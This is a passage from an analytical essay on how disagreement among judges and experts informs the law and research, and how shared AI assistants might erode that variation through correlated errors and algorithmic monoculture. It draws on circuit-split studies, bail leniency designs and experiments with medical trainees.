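Suppose an early ruling makes owners liable whenever an aggressive dog bites someone. A later judge who sympathises with dog owners hears a case about a bite on a fenced farm. The judge holds that the earlier ruling concerned a dog in a crowded park, and that an owner who keeps an aggressive dog away from the public is not liable. The rule now depends on both whether the dog is aggressive and where the owner keeps it, and will probably fit future cases better, even if the judge only wanted this owner to win.

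Distinguishing a precedent takes effort, so a judge who roughly agrees with it will leave it alone. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore find that disagreement among judges makes the law more precise, although judges with an agenda also push it away from the best rule. They conclude that the law improves on average as it evolves, even though each judge is biased. They named this result after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who thought the eccentricities of individual judges balance one another.

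This result is theoretical, and it depends on judges drawing distinctions that matter. For example, a judge who distinguished a case by the colour of the dog would make the rule longer without improving it.

AI assistance could make relevant differences between cases easier to find, which would help a judge who dislikes a precedent distinguish it. But a judge already persuaded by the assistant that the usual answer is right would have no reason to look for a difference. Easier research would then refine the law only where some judges still wanted a different result.

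### Doubts about percolation

A serious objection to percolation is that it harms litigants whose cases are decided before the Supreme Court settles the question. William Rehnquist, who later became Chief Justice, wrote in 1986 that percolation is "of little solace to the litigant who lost years ago" when the Supreme Court eventually adopts that litigant's argument. Until the Court rules, everyone else has to plan without knowing what the law will be.

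Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, doubt that the justices usually learn enough from disagreement among lower courts to justify letting it continue. Their main argument is that the justices would get most of the same ideas anyway, from the parties, scholars and outside groups, who file about 800 briefs a term. Lower-court judges can add something distinctive when the question is how a rule would work in a courtroom, and Coenen and Davis compare them to a violinist who can tell a composer whether a passage is playable. On questions about policing or employment, police officers and employers may know more than judges do.

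Several rulings on one question give the justices a wider range of facts than a single case does. Coenen and Davis accept that this could stop the justices from designing a rule around one unusual dispute, but only if they study the facts of the other cases. Outside groups could also describe those facts in their briefs, or the Court could avoid the problem by ruling narrowly.

Splits might also work as experiments, because the justices can see what happens under each rule. In *Perry v. New Hampshire*, the Court considered whether judges must always screen eyewitness identifications made in suggestive circumstances before a jury hears them. Most of the justices feared that this would burden trial courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that four circuits already had such a rule and had seen no flood of claims. But as Coenen and Davis point out, she cited only the four rulings that had adopted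 the rule and gave no figures. Even with figures, the effect of a legal rule would be hard to separate from other differences between regions.

Coenen and Davis conclude that the benefits of letting a legal question percolate through the lower courts outweigh the drawbacks only in limited circumstances. If they are right, the justices would lose little if AI led the lower courts to agree sooner. But their argument relies on briefs to supply the variety that lower courts would no longer provide, and lawyers and judges buy research tools from the same companies. If the briefs also became more alike, independent rulings would be harder to replace.

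Shauku looked for signs of learning in 151 splits between courts that were active between 1998 and 2010, covering police searches, employment discrimination, securities and labour law. By the end of 2015, only 46 had ended. The Supreme Court settled 39, the courts of appeals reached agreement on six, and Congress settled one by changing the law. The other 105 had produced no national rule and were still costing people money and leaving them uncertain about the law.

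Shauku reasoned that if the justices were waiting to learn, most resolutions should come between two and six years after a split began. Only six of the 46 did, while 17 came sooner and 23 later. The early ones may not be a problem, since at least three courts had already ruled in 88% of them. The late ones are harder to defend, because nearly half of those splits lasted ten years or more after enough courts had ruled.

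The outcomes also did not suggest that the justices and judges were drawing on the earlier rulings. The position held by most courts won 48% of the time, and the position of the court that started the conflict won 52%. Courts with more experience of a subject did no better, except perhaps in labour law.

These results weaken the case for percolation, but the outcomes weaken it less than they seem to. With only 46 resolutions, the majority's true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to just over 60%. In the larger set of splits that Clark and Kastellec used, earlier researchers found that the justices tended to side with the majority. The Court also chooses which splits to settle. If it passed over the splits where most courts seemed right and took up those where most seemed wrong, the majority would often lose, even though the justices had learned a great deal from the lower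 courts.

The low rate of resolution is a more serious difficulty, and it is not limited to Shauku's four subjects. Beim and Rader (2024), in *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda*, cite their earlier finding that two thirds of splits are never resolved, although almost all of these continue to produce lawsuits. Their 2024 study of 119 splits found that the Court was more likely to take up questions that divided Democratic appointees from Republican appointees. Technical questions with no political side are therefore more likely to stay unsettled. On those questions, an AI system that led every court to the same reasonable answer might give litigants the uniformity that the Supreme Court does not.

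### How courts learn from one another

Courts of appeals, like the Supreme Court, can learn from earlier rulings. In *The Path of Law*, Taboni (2025) collected more than 1,300 decisions in which a court of appeals faced a question that was new to it. The questions were active between 1993 and 2021, and the courts split on 35% of them.

Taboni compared each court's political leaning with that of the courts that had ruled before it. The further a court was politically from an earlier court, the more likely it was to disagree with a ruling that matched the earlier court's leaning, and the more likely it was to agree with one that went against that leaning. A conservative court apparently takes notice when a very liberal one reaches a conservative result. The order in which courts ruled also mattered in ways that would be hard to explain if each court ignored the others. Former law clerks told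 Taboni that their judges used other courts' opinions as guides on new questions but did not always follow them.

Learning of this kind should improve individual rulings, but it makes agreement between courts weaker evidence that they are right. Bruhl's *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (2014) considers how much weight the Supreme Court should give to a majority of lower-court judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time and decides independently, an answer chosen by ten out of fifteen is almost 90% likely to be right. The figure is lower if some of the ten were following the others. Courts of appeals try to keep federal law uniform, so a large majority may partly reflect judges following one another.

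In the worst case, later rulings add no information. Economists call this an informational cascade. Suppose again that each court's own reading of the law is right 70% of the time, and that the first two courts choose A because both readings favoured it. A third court's reading favours B, but its judges know that two equally good courts favoured A. They sensibly conclude that A is still 70% likely to be right and rule for A. The fourth court and every court after it are in the same position. Ten courts may agree on A although only the first two rulings contained any information. At the outset, there was a 9% chance that the first two would both be wrong.

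Real courts defer to each other less than this, or they would rarely split after the second ruling. But they sometimes abandon a position to join the others. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit replaced its earlier ruling and agreed with four other circuits that police do not conduct a search when they point a thermal camera at a house. The Supreme Court then took the case, *Kyllo v. United States*, and rejected the view that all five courts shared.

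### What shared AI research tools would do

A shared AI system could have the same effect as a cascade even if no court has read another's opinion. The table shows how much the justices should infer from agreement among ten courts, assuming that each court working alone is right 70% of the time, as is the AI system.

| How the ten courts reached the same answer | Independent rulings it is worth | Chance that the answer is right |
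|---|---|---|
| Each decided alone | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| Six adopted the AI system's answer and four decided alone | 5 | 98.6% |
| Eight followed the first two | 2 | 84.5% |
| All ten adopted the AI system's answer | 1 | 70% |

The justices would see ten courts in agreement in every row. Unless they knew how the courts had used AI, they might treat one opinion as if it were ten. Some justices rely on such agreement. In a 2011 case about the Speedy Trial Act, the majority said that the consistent view of nearly all the courts of appeals deserved "strong consideration". In another case that year, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the Court does not decide questions "by a show of hands". Roberts's approach would keep the justices from overestimating the agreement, but only after they had decided to hear the question.

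Disagreement between lower courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case, so an error that every court shared would be less likely to reach it. Ten independent courts that were each right 70% of the time would all choose the same wrong answer about six times in a million. If they all adopted the answer of an AI system that was right 90% of the time, they would all be wrong one time in ten. The Supreme Court defended the courts' independence on similar grounds in 1900, warning that otherwise a mistake could spread until "the whole country was tied down to an unsound principle".

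Yet the country might be better off with the AI system. If ten independent courts are each right 70% of the time, then on average about 30% of them apply the wrong rule to any given question. If the Supreme Court then resolves a third of the splits, always correctly, that share falls to about 20%. A shared system that was right more than 80% of the time would put fewer people under the wrong rule, and everyone would know the rule sooner. However, its mistakes would be much harder to find, because no court would have ruled the other way. This would matter more if unnoticed mistakes lasted a long time, or if lawyers stopped challenging rules that every court had accepted.

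The table also suggests that a few independent courts can preserve most of the information. When four courts decide independently, their agreement is still very strong evidence, because at least one would almost certainly disagree with the AI system if it were wrong. Using different AI products might help less, because the models in Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment tended to make the same mistakes. Questions of federal law may be different, since a court of appeals also hears lawyers argue both sides, and the losing side has a strong reason to attack an AI system's answer.

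American judges who use AI use it mostly for research, so AI is most likely to affect circuit splits by changing which rulings they read. Shauku cites research by Stefanie Lindquist, who found that the Supreme Court was almost twice as likely to side with courts that knowingly departed from another circuit as with courts that did so without realising. A tool that reliably found the other circuit's ruling would prevent many accidental splits, with little loss. A court that still disagreed after reading the ruling would give the justices better evidence than before.

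Whether AI has had either effect is unknown. The splits that Clark and Kastellec studied were resolved by 1995, Shauku's were active by 2010, and Taboni's questions run only to 2021, so these studies mostly describe courts that worked without language models. The 97 splits listed for 2025 show that the courts of appeals still disagree often, but one year's list cannot show a trend. If the number falls, the total alone will not show whether judges have stopped overlooking one another's rulings or have started to rely on the same answer.

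## Differences between judges as natural experiments

Circuit splits show which legal questions are open, but they rarely show how each rule affects people, because regions differ in too many other ways. Trial judges in one courthouse are easier to compare, because they apply the same law to the same local population and many courts assign cases to them at random. In what economists call a leniency design, researchers use the differences between these judges to estimate the effects of a decision, which is possible only while the judges differ.

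### What a bail court cannot see

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court never learns what the people it detained would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to explain why this makes it hard to compare judges with algorithms. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release.

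Researchers cannot safely infer what detained defendants would have done if released from the outcomes of released defendants of the same age and with the same record. The judge may have detained someone for making a threat in the courtroom, and the data would not show it.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a court randomly sends 1,000 defendants to each of two bail judges, with these results.

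| | Milder judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 600 |
| Released, then missed court or were rearrested | 160 | 90 |
| Detained | 200 | 400 |

Chance made the two groups of defendants about equally risky. If the stricter judge had heard the milder judge's cases, about 600 of those defendants would have been released, and about 90 of them would have missed court or been arrested again. The milder judge released 200 more people, and 70 more missed court or were arrested again. So if the milder judge released everyone the stricter judge would have, about 35% of the additional 200 missed court or were arrested again, compared with only 15% of the people the stricter judge released. Assuming that the people the stricter judge detained would have behaved like those the judge released would therefore badly underestimate their risk.

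We don't know how many of the 200 people whom even the milder judge detained would have failed if released. If the court had released everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 16%, if none of those 200 failed, to 36%, if all of them did. The stricter judge's cases alone would leave a range of 9% to 49%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data give an exact answer. They consider the necessary assumptions too strong for many purposes, so they also calculate ranges for when those assumptions fail. In this example, the range is as wide as the share of defendants whom the milder judge detains. If an AI assistant led both judges to release the same 700 people, the range would widen from 20 percentage points to 30.

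### Estimating the effect of a decision

Researchers can also use the two judges to measure whether release helps people keep their jobs. Employment records cover everyone, but they don't show whether a detained woman would have kept her job if released. Comparing detained people with released people would mislead, because the people judges detain may have had worse job prospects to begin with.

Suppose instead that 46% of all the milder judge's defendants later have work, compared with 44% of the stricter judge's. The milder judge's release rate is 20 percentage points higher, and the employment rate among that judge's defendants is two points higher. If the judge affects employment only through the decision to release or detain, release raises the chance of work by 2 ÷ 20, or ten percentage points, for the people on whom the judges disagree.

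With many judges, the calculation becomes a ratio of covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together:

effect of release = covariance(leniency, outcome) ÷ covariance(leniency, release)

Leniency here is the release rate of the judge who heard the case. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method in detail, including the adjustments needed when a court assigns cases at random only within certain groups, such as cases that arrive on the same shift.

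The estimate is only as precise as the judges' differences allow. Its variance is approximately:

variance ≈ σ² ÷ (n × V)

Here σ² is the error variance (the variation in the outcome that the decision does not explain), *n* is the number of cases, and *V* is the variance of leniency across judges. The formula assumes a one-for-one first stage, meaning that a judge whose leniency is one point higher releases one percentage point more defendants.

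The error in the estimate is the average, across cases, of leniency (measured from its mean) times the unexplained part of the outcome, divided by *V*. That average has a variance of σ²*V*/*n*, and dividing the average by *V* divides its variance by *V*², so the error has a variance of σ²/(*nV*).

Since *V* is the square of the spread in release rates, a modest fall in the spread considerably increases the number of cases a study needs. The next table shows that number for estimating an effect with a standard error of two percentage points, when the outcome is yes-or-no and has an error variance of 0.25.

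| Standard deviation of judges' release rates | Cases needed | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62,500 | 1 |
| 5 points | 250,000 | 4 times |
| 2 points | 1,562,500 | 25 times |

Partial reliance on a shared assistant would be enough to cause these changes. If every judge accepted its recommendation in a random half of cases and decided the rest alone, the spread would fall from 10 points to 5, and at four fifths of cases it would fall to 2. A large city might supply 62,500 bail cases within a few years, but few courts could ever supply 1.5 million comparable ones.

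### What researchers have learned this way

Goldin, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used differences between bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. They found that detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced formal employment and had no net effect on future crime. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, put the fall in employment at nearly ten percentage points and estimated that someone held for three days lost an average of $29,000 over a working life. They warned that the estimates were noisy, as one would expect from a method that uses only the differences between judges.

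In a separate study, Stevenson (2016) also found that detention raised the chance of conviction, by 6.6 percentage points from an average of 50%. Almost all of the increase came from a 5.3-point rise in guilty pleas.

Dobbie and Yang also examined whether detention harms whole communities. Detention policies aren't randomly assigned to counties, so they compared changes across counties between 2000 and 2010. Where detention rates rose by ten points more, poverty rose by 1.41 points more and employment fell by 2.06 points more. They called this analysis exploratory. A county that starts jailing more people may be changing in other ways too, and studies of individual defendants would face a similar difficulty if judges stopped differing.

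The method also produced some of the best-known evidence in favour of algorithms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could have made better bail decisions than New York City's judges. Judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not see what those people would have done if released. The random assignment of cases to judges let them check some of the algorithm's choices.

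In the two-judge example, the test starts with the 800 people the milder judge released, whose behaviour the court knows. The algorithm then detains, on paper, the 200 it rates riskiest, which leaves 600 on release, as many as the stricter judge allowed. If only 70 of those 600 failed, the algorithm would have beaten the stricter judge, whose 600 releases produced 90 failures. The test uses no guesses about people whom both judges detained, but it can only evaluate detaining more people than the milder judge did. If all judges released the same share, there would be no milder judge to start from.

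In simulations, an algorithm cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges took their additional detainees from all levels of risk rather than jailing the next riskiest people.

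Those figures describe what would happen if courts obeyed the algorithm, not what would happen if it only advised judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which used a simpler tool. Judges followed the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

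Researchers have since used random assignment to study when judges are right to override an algorithm. In work by Angelova and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a subset of 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but a court could use such results to train judges or improve its software, and it could not get them if every judge followed the recommendation.

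### How convergence weakens the evidence

Judges at the extremes provide most of the information. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads release 50%, 60% and 80% of defendants. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the method in effect compares every pair of judges and weights each comparison by the square of the gap between them. With gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points, the widest pair receives about 64% of the weight. If the most lenient judge started following an assistant and released 65% instead of 80%, the variance in release rates, *V*, would fall to a quarter of its former value, and a study would need four times as many cases for the same precision. Asking only the most unusual judge to use the assistant could therefore damage the data as much as an assistant that halved every gap.

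Convergence can also bias the estimates. Researchers estimate a judge's leniency from the judge's own decisions. If a judge has heard ten cases, releasing one more person raises the measured release rate by ten percentage points. The measure then partly reflects that person's circumstances, which random assignment was supposed to remove from the comparison. With the standard estimator, the bias is roughly that of a naive comparison between released and detained people, divided by the F statistic. This statistic measures how strongly the judge's identity predicts the decision, so it tends to fall as judges become more alike.

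Suppose F is 21 when judges' release rates have a spread of 10 percentage points. F would fall to about 6 at a spread of 5 points and to about 1.8 at 2 points. The remaining bias, as a share of the naive comparison's bias, would rise from about 5% to 17% and then to 56%.

Researchers can largely avoid this bias by leaving each case out when they calculate its judge's leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that does so and works even when F is small. They applied it to an earlier study of American startups that relied on differences between patent examiners, and confirmed that winning a patent led startups to obtain more patents later, though the size and precision of the effects depended on the estimator. Correcting the bias doesn't restore the precision that a study loses when judges become more alike.

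AI might help researchers recover a little of that precision by reducing σ². In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) had a language model read the abstracts of scientific papers in a trial of open access and predict which would receive more citations. In the best case, adding its predictions to the analysis improved precision as much as nearly 50% more data would have. They also tried the technique on 1,003 defendants in Washington, D.C., whom the court had randomly assigned to judges. When they asked the model about one defendant at a time, it predicted that none would reoffend, so they had it compare defendants in pairs. A 50% gain is useful, but offsetting a fall in the spread from 10 points to 5 would take 300% more data.

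It is not known whether AI has already narrowed the spread between judges' decisions. More than 60% of Americans lived in places that used risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 figure in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). But judges often override these tools, and research on the tools' effects mostly concerns average decisions, not the spread.

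### Which defendants the estimates describe

A leniency design measures effects only for people whose treatment depends on the judge, not for defendants whom every judge would release or every judge would detain. The $29,000 loss, for example, applies to people on whom the Philadelphia and Miami judges disagreed. This group often matters most for policy, because a small change in the rules would affect it first.

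AI assistance could change which defendants judges disagree about. Suppose judges used to disagree about 20 defendants in every 100, mostly people with middling records. An assistant that recommended release for all 20 might leave disagreement about only four, perhaps because those four had said something alarming in court or lived in circumstances the software did not record. A new study would measure the effect of detention on those four. If it found a smaller loss of earnings than before, researchers could not tell whether detention had become less harmful or whether the judges were now disagreeing about different people.

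Researchers can compare the defendants judges still disagree about with defendants in general on recorded features such as age and prior arrests. The comparison helps less when the disagreement comes from facts nobody recorded.

### When judges respond differently to advice

The method also assumes monotonicity, which *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) explains to mean that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. All judges must therefore rank defendants in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they use for release.

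Judges often break this rule. In Stevenson's study, the magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery. Most judges in the 1974 sentencing experiment were similarly uneven. A leniency design needs level noise, the difference in judges' overall severity. This unevenness, called pattern noise, is useless to the design and can distort it. Stevenson therefore used differences within each magistrate's record as well as between magistrates.

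If judges respond differently to AI advice, they can create new violations. Suppose the milder judge ignores an assistant and the stricter judge follows it, so that she now releases some people he would detain. Out of every 100 defendants, she alone would detain 30 and he alone would detain ten. Detention lowers the chance of work by 10 percentage points for each of the 30 and by 30 points for each of the ten, so each group loses an expected three jobs. The two judges' defendants therefore have the same employment rate, although she detains 20 more people in every 100. The study would conclude that detention has no effect on employment, even though it lowered the chance of work for all 40 people.

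The danger is probably smaller than this example suggests. Estimates remain meaningful under the weaker condition that the judges who would release a given defendant are more lenient on average than those who would not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite research by Sigstad on panels, where several judges decide the same case and their rankings can be compared directly. Violations of the stricter condition were common, but not severe enough to bias the estimates much. But that evidence comes from judges' existing habits, and uneven use of AI could produce larger differences. The available statistical tests probably catch only gross violations.

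AI could also make the assumption more plausible. An assistant that gave every judge the same ranking of defendants by risk, but left each judge to choose a cutoff, would remove pattern noise and preserve level noise. Judges would still treat people unequally, but leniency studies would be more reliable. An assistant that recommended release or detention would be more likely to remove both kinds of noise.

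A further assumption is that the judge affects the defendant only through the decision being studied. If some judges used AI to write release conditions, such as curfews or reporting requirements, those conditions might affect whether defendants kept their jobs. A difference in employment between two judges' defendants could then come from the conditions as well as the release rate.

### What algorithms learn from inconsistent people

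AI developers rely on the same variation, since they often train their systems on past human decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a recruiter who can interview only one of two candidates and is prejudiced against the better one. Sometimes a passing mood leads the recruiter to choose the better candidate anyway. An engineer then trains an algorithm on the results without knowing who was interviewed.

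Suppose one type of candidate would pass an interview 60% of the time and another type 30%. If a recruiter picks the better type in 40% of decisions, the better type passes in 24% of all cases (0.4 × 0.6) and the weaker type in 18% (0.6 × 0.3), so the algorithm learns to prefer the better type. If the recruiter is more consistent and picks the better type only 20% of the time, the better type passes in 12% of cases and the weaker type in 24%, so the algorithm learns the recruiter's prejudice against the better type.

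Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. Candidates whom the algorithm chose but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both. The gains came from unconventional candidates, including people without degrees from elite colleges, whom the screeners had previously judged inconsistently. When the screeners learned the algorithm's recommendations, they deferred to them, so their new decisions would contain less of the inconsistency that a later algorithm could learn from.

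When experts consistently make the same choice, there is too little disagreement between them to help with missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in those outcomes by assuming that the consistent experts are right. This is reasonable if the experts judged independently, but if they all followed the same assistant, the method would treat the assistant's mistakes as correct answers and train the next system on them.

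Audits of the assistant have the same gap. European law requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can be too high. If the assistant wrongly recommends detention and the judge complies, nobody sees the error. An auditor can find such errors only where some judges released people against the assistant's advice.

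### The price of the data

None of this justifies keeping judges inconsistent. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the New York bail study, cites the unequal treatment of similar defendants as evidence that criminal justice fails at its central task. In the two-judge example, 200 people in every 1,000 go to jail only because of the judge they drew. If each loses $29,000, they lose $5.8 million in total. When the milder judge releases them instead, there are 70 more missed court dates or arrests, and some of those arrests may be for crimes with victims. More than 40% of the people detained in Philadelphia and Miami were never convicted.

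Dobbie and Yang suggest that ending money bail could raise Americans' earnings by as much as $80.91 billion a year, though with considerable uncertainty. Without evidence from judges who decided similar cases differently, a legislature would have much less idea whether such a reform was worth trying.

But Cowgill calls arbitrary differences between judges an inefficient and poorly targeted way to get that evidence. By the formula above, a study that needs 62,500 cases when judges' release rates have a spread of 10 points would need only 2,500 if a court settled doubtful cases by lottery. This is because a lottery works like a court where half the judges release everyone and half release no one. Deliberate randomisation could therefore answer the same question while exposing far fewer people to chance.

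## Panels, second opinions and shared errors

Many institutions ask several experts to judge the same case, hoping that one will catch what another misses. A second radiologist may read a scan, and three judges may hear an appeal. This helps only if the experts make mistakes on different cases.

Suppose three readers each get 20 of 100 scans wrong, and the majority decides. If all three are wrong on the same 20 scans, the majority is also wrong on those 20, and the extra readers add nothing. If no two readers ever err on the same scan, the majority is always right. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10 scans on average. An AI assistant could therefore cut each independent reader's errors from 20 to 15 and still raise the panel's errors from about 10 to 15, if all three then erred on the same scans.

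### Counting independent opinions

Error correlation, written *r*, measures the overlap. It is 0 when readers' errors are independent and 1 when they always make the same ones. If every pair among *N* readers has the same correlation, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent readers:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

To see why, let each reader's error have variance σ². The variance of the summed errors has *N* terms of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of readers. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The average of *M* independent readers has variance σ²/*M*, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula above for *M*. Leslie Kish used the formula for surveys in the 1960s, and Kohli (2026) applied it to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

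*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.77 among three language models and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three readers count as about 2.1 independent ones, and at 0.77 as about 1.2. Adding readers soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. At 0.2, even a hundred readers count as fewer than five.

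A second opinion also loses value when readers' errors are more correlated. Suppose two readers are each wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the hospital investigates whenever they disagree. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the second reader would contradict about 13 of the first reader's 20 mistakes. At 0.77, the second reader would contradict about four.

The formula is exact for averages but not for votes, whose accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread across scans. If the three readers' 60 mistakes fell on 30 scans, with two readers wrong about each, the majority would be wrong about all 30. That is more mistakes than any single reader made, although the correlation between their errors would be only about 0.4.

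### How each judge can improve while the group gets worse

In the sentencing example from the first section, the assistant raised the judges' bias from one year to two and cut their noise from three years to one. Averaging the sentences of nine independent judges cuts the noise to a third, but it does not reduce the bias, because an error that all the judges share does not cancel out.

| | Mean squared error of one judge | Mean squared error of the average of nine |
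|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 9/9 = 2 |
| After the assistant | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1/9 ≈ 4.1 |

The assistant halves each judge's error while doubling the error in the group's average. Courts seldom average sentences, but a commission that set a guideline at the average of past sentences would be relying on judges' errors to cancel out.

The reverse holds when the assistant removes enough noise to make up for the bias it adds. Here it lowers squared noise by 8 and raises squared bias by 3, so it improves the average of *N* judges only if 8/*N* is more than 3, which means only for one or two judges. If the judges' deviations are already correlated, the effective number of independent judges replaces *N*. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.1 independent judges, so the assistant would improve their average too.

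An assistant that added no bias would help a group of any size. But a suggestion must be more accurate to improve a group's average than to improve its members' individual judgments. In the example, where each judge moves two thirds of the way towards the suggestion, any suggestion between zero and nine years would reduce the typical judge's error, but only one between about 2.4 and 6.6 years would improve the average of nine judges.

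If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If all three followed an assistant that was right 75% of the time, each judge would be right more often, but the panel would be right less often. A majority of nine such judges is right 90% of the time, so an assistant they all followed would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve the panel's decisions. Real judges on a panel are not independent, since they read the same briefs and discuss the case, so a less accurate assistant could still improve their decisions.

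Researchers call the use of one shared system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the argument to courts and warns that relying on one system would expose them to correlated failures, even if that system were more accurate than the alternatives.

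Raghavan has since taken a milder view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They doubt, for instance, that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere they apply, and they think the objections with merit are not decisive in general. The sentencing example is compatible with their conclusion because it depends on the assistant adding bias.

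### Lung scans and the timing of AI help

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China that tested whether AI makes people's errors overlap more. The 576 medical trainees learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans in a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then classified 30 new scans as malignant or benign. Surgery had confirmed the 15 malignant cases, and the 15 benign ones had shown no significant change in three years. The AI outlined each suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as volume. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

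In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four equal groups, which had the AI during the workshop, the diagnosis, both or neither. The trainees never discussed a case, but the researchers calculated the majority diagnosis of every possible trio within each group. They then compared each trio's accuracy with an independence benchmark, the accuracy it would have reached if its members' errors had been independent.

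The second experiment divided another 240 trainees into three groups. One had no AI, another had it only for the first 15 scans, and the third saw a reduced version in the workshop, with just the outline and the probability. The results cover the final 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed without AI.

| When trainees had AI | One trainee | Trio's majority | Independence benchmark | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
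| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Workshop and diagnosis | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
| Workshop only (reduced version) | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |
| First 15 scans only | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |

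AI improved the individuals and the trios in every group, so the trainees avoided the outcome in the sentencing example. But when they had AI affected how much they gained from voting. In the first experiment, trainees without AI gained 2.7 points from voting, out of a possible 7.8 that they would have gained if their errors had been independent. Those who had AI only in the workshop gained 2.3 of a possible 8.7, and those who had it only during the diagnosis gained 7.1 of a possible 9.4.

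He et al. suggest that using AI in the workshop gave everyone a similar way of reading scans, while trainees who saw the AI's suggestions during the work compared them with their own judgments and kept different approaches. The experiments did not measure how the trainees reasoned. The first experiment may also have a simpler explanation. Trainees who had AI only during the diagnosis disagreed with it in 67% of judgments when it was wrong and in 23% when it was right. They mostly avoided its five errors, while it corrected many mistakes they would otherwise have shared. This cannot explain the second experiment, where the gap stayed small after the trainees no longer had the AI.

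If every trainee had accepted the AI's answers, each would have been right on 83.3% of the scans, which is better than the average trainee in any group of the first experiment. Every trio would also have scored 83.3%, 5.5 points below the trios that had AI throughout and sometimes overruled it.

The evidence that workshop AI increased shared errors is weaker than the evidence that AI during the diagnosis reduced them. The gap widened by only 1.3 points in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. The significance tests compared thousands of random sets of trios drawn from the same trainees and scans, so they can't show whether other scans would produce the same increase. The raw number of shared mistakes fell in every group with AI, partly because the trainees made fewer mistakes. For each error by a trainee without AI in the first experiment, an average of 47 of the other 83 trainees made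 the same error. The average was 41 with workshop AI and 26 with AI during the diagnosis.

The kind of error also changed, which overall accuracy does not show. In the first experiment, trios that had AI only during the diagnosis missed more cancers than trios that never had it (21.6% against 17.5%) but raised fewer false alarms (13.2% against 41.5%). Only the trios that had AI in both phases did better on both measures, whereas in the second experiment both groups that had AI did. All the participants were novices, so experienced doctors might respond differently.

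### Different AI systems, similar mistakes

An institution might try to keep its experts from making the same errors by giving them AI systems from different suppliers. The contract experiment by Arbel and Hoffman suggested that this would help little, and larger studies from 2026 support that conclusion.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models from twelve developers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote at the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have been right about 98% of the time.

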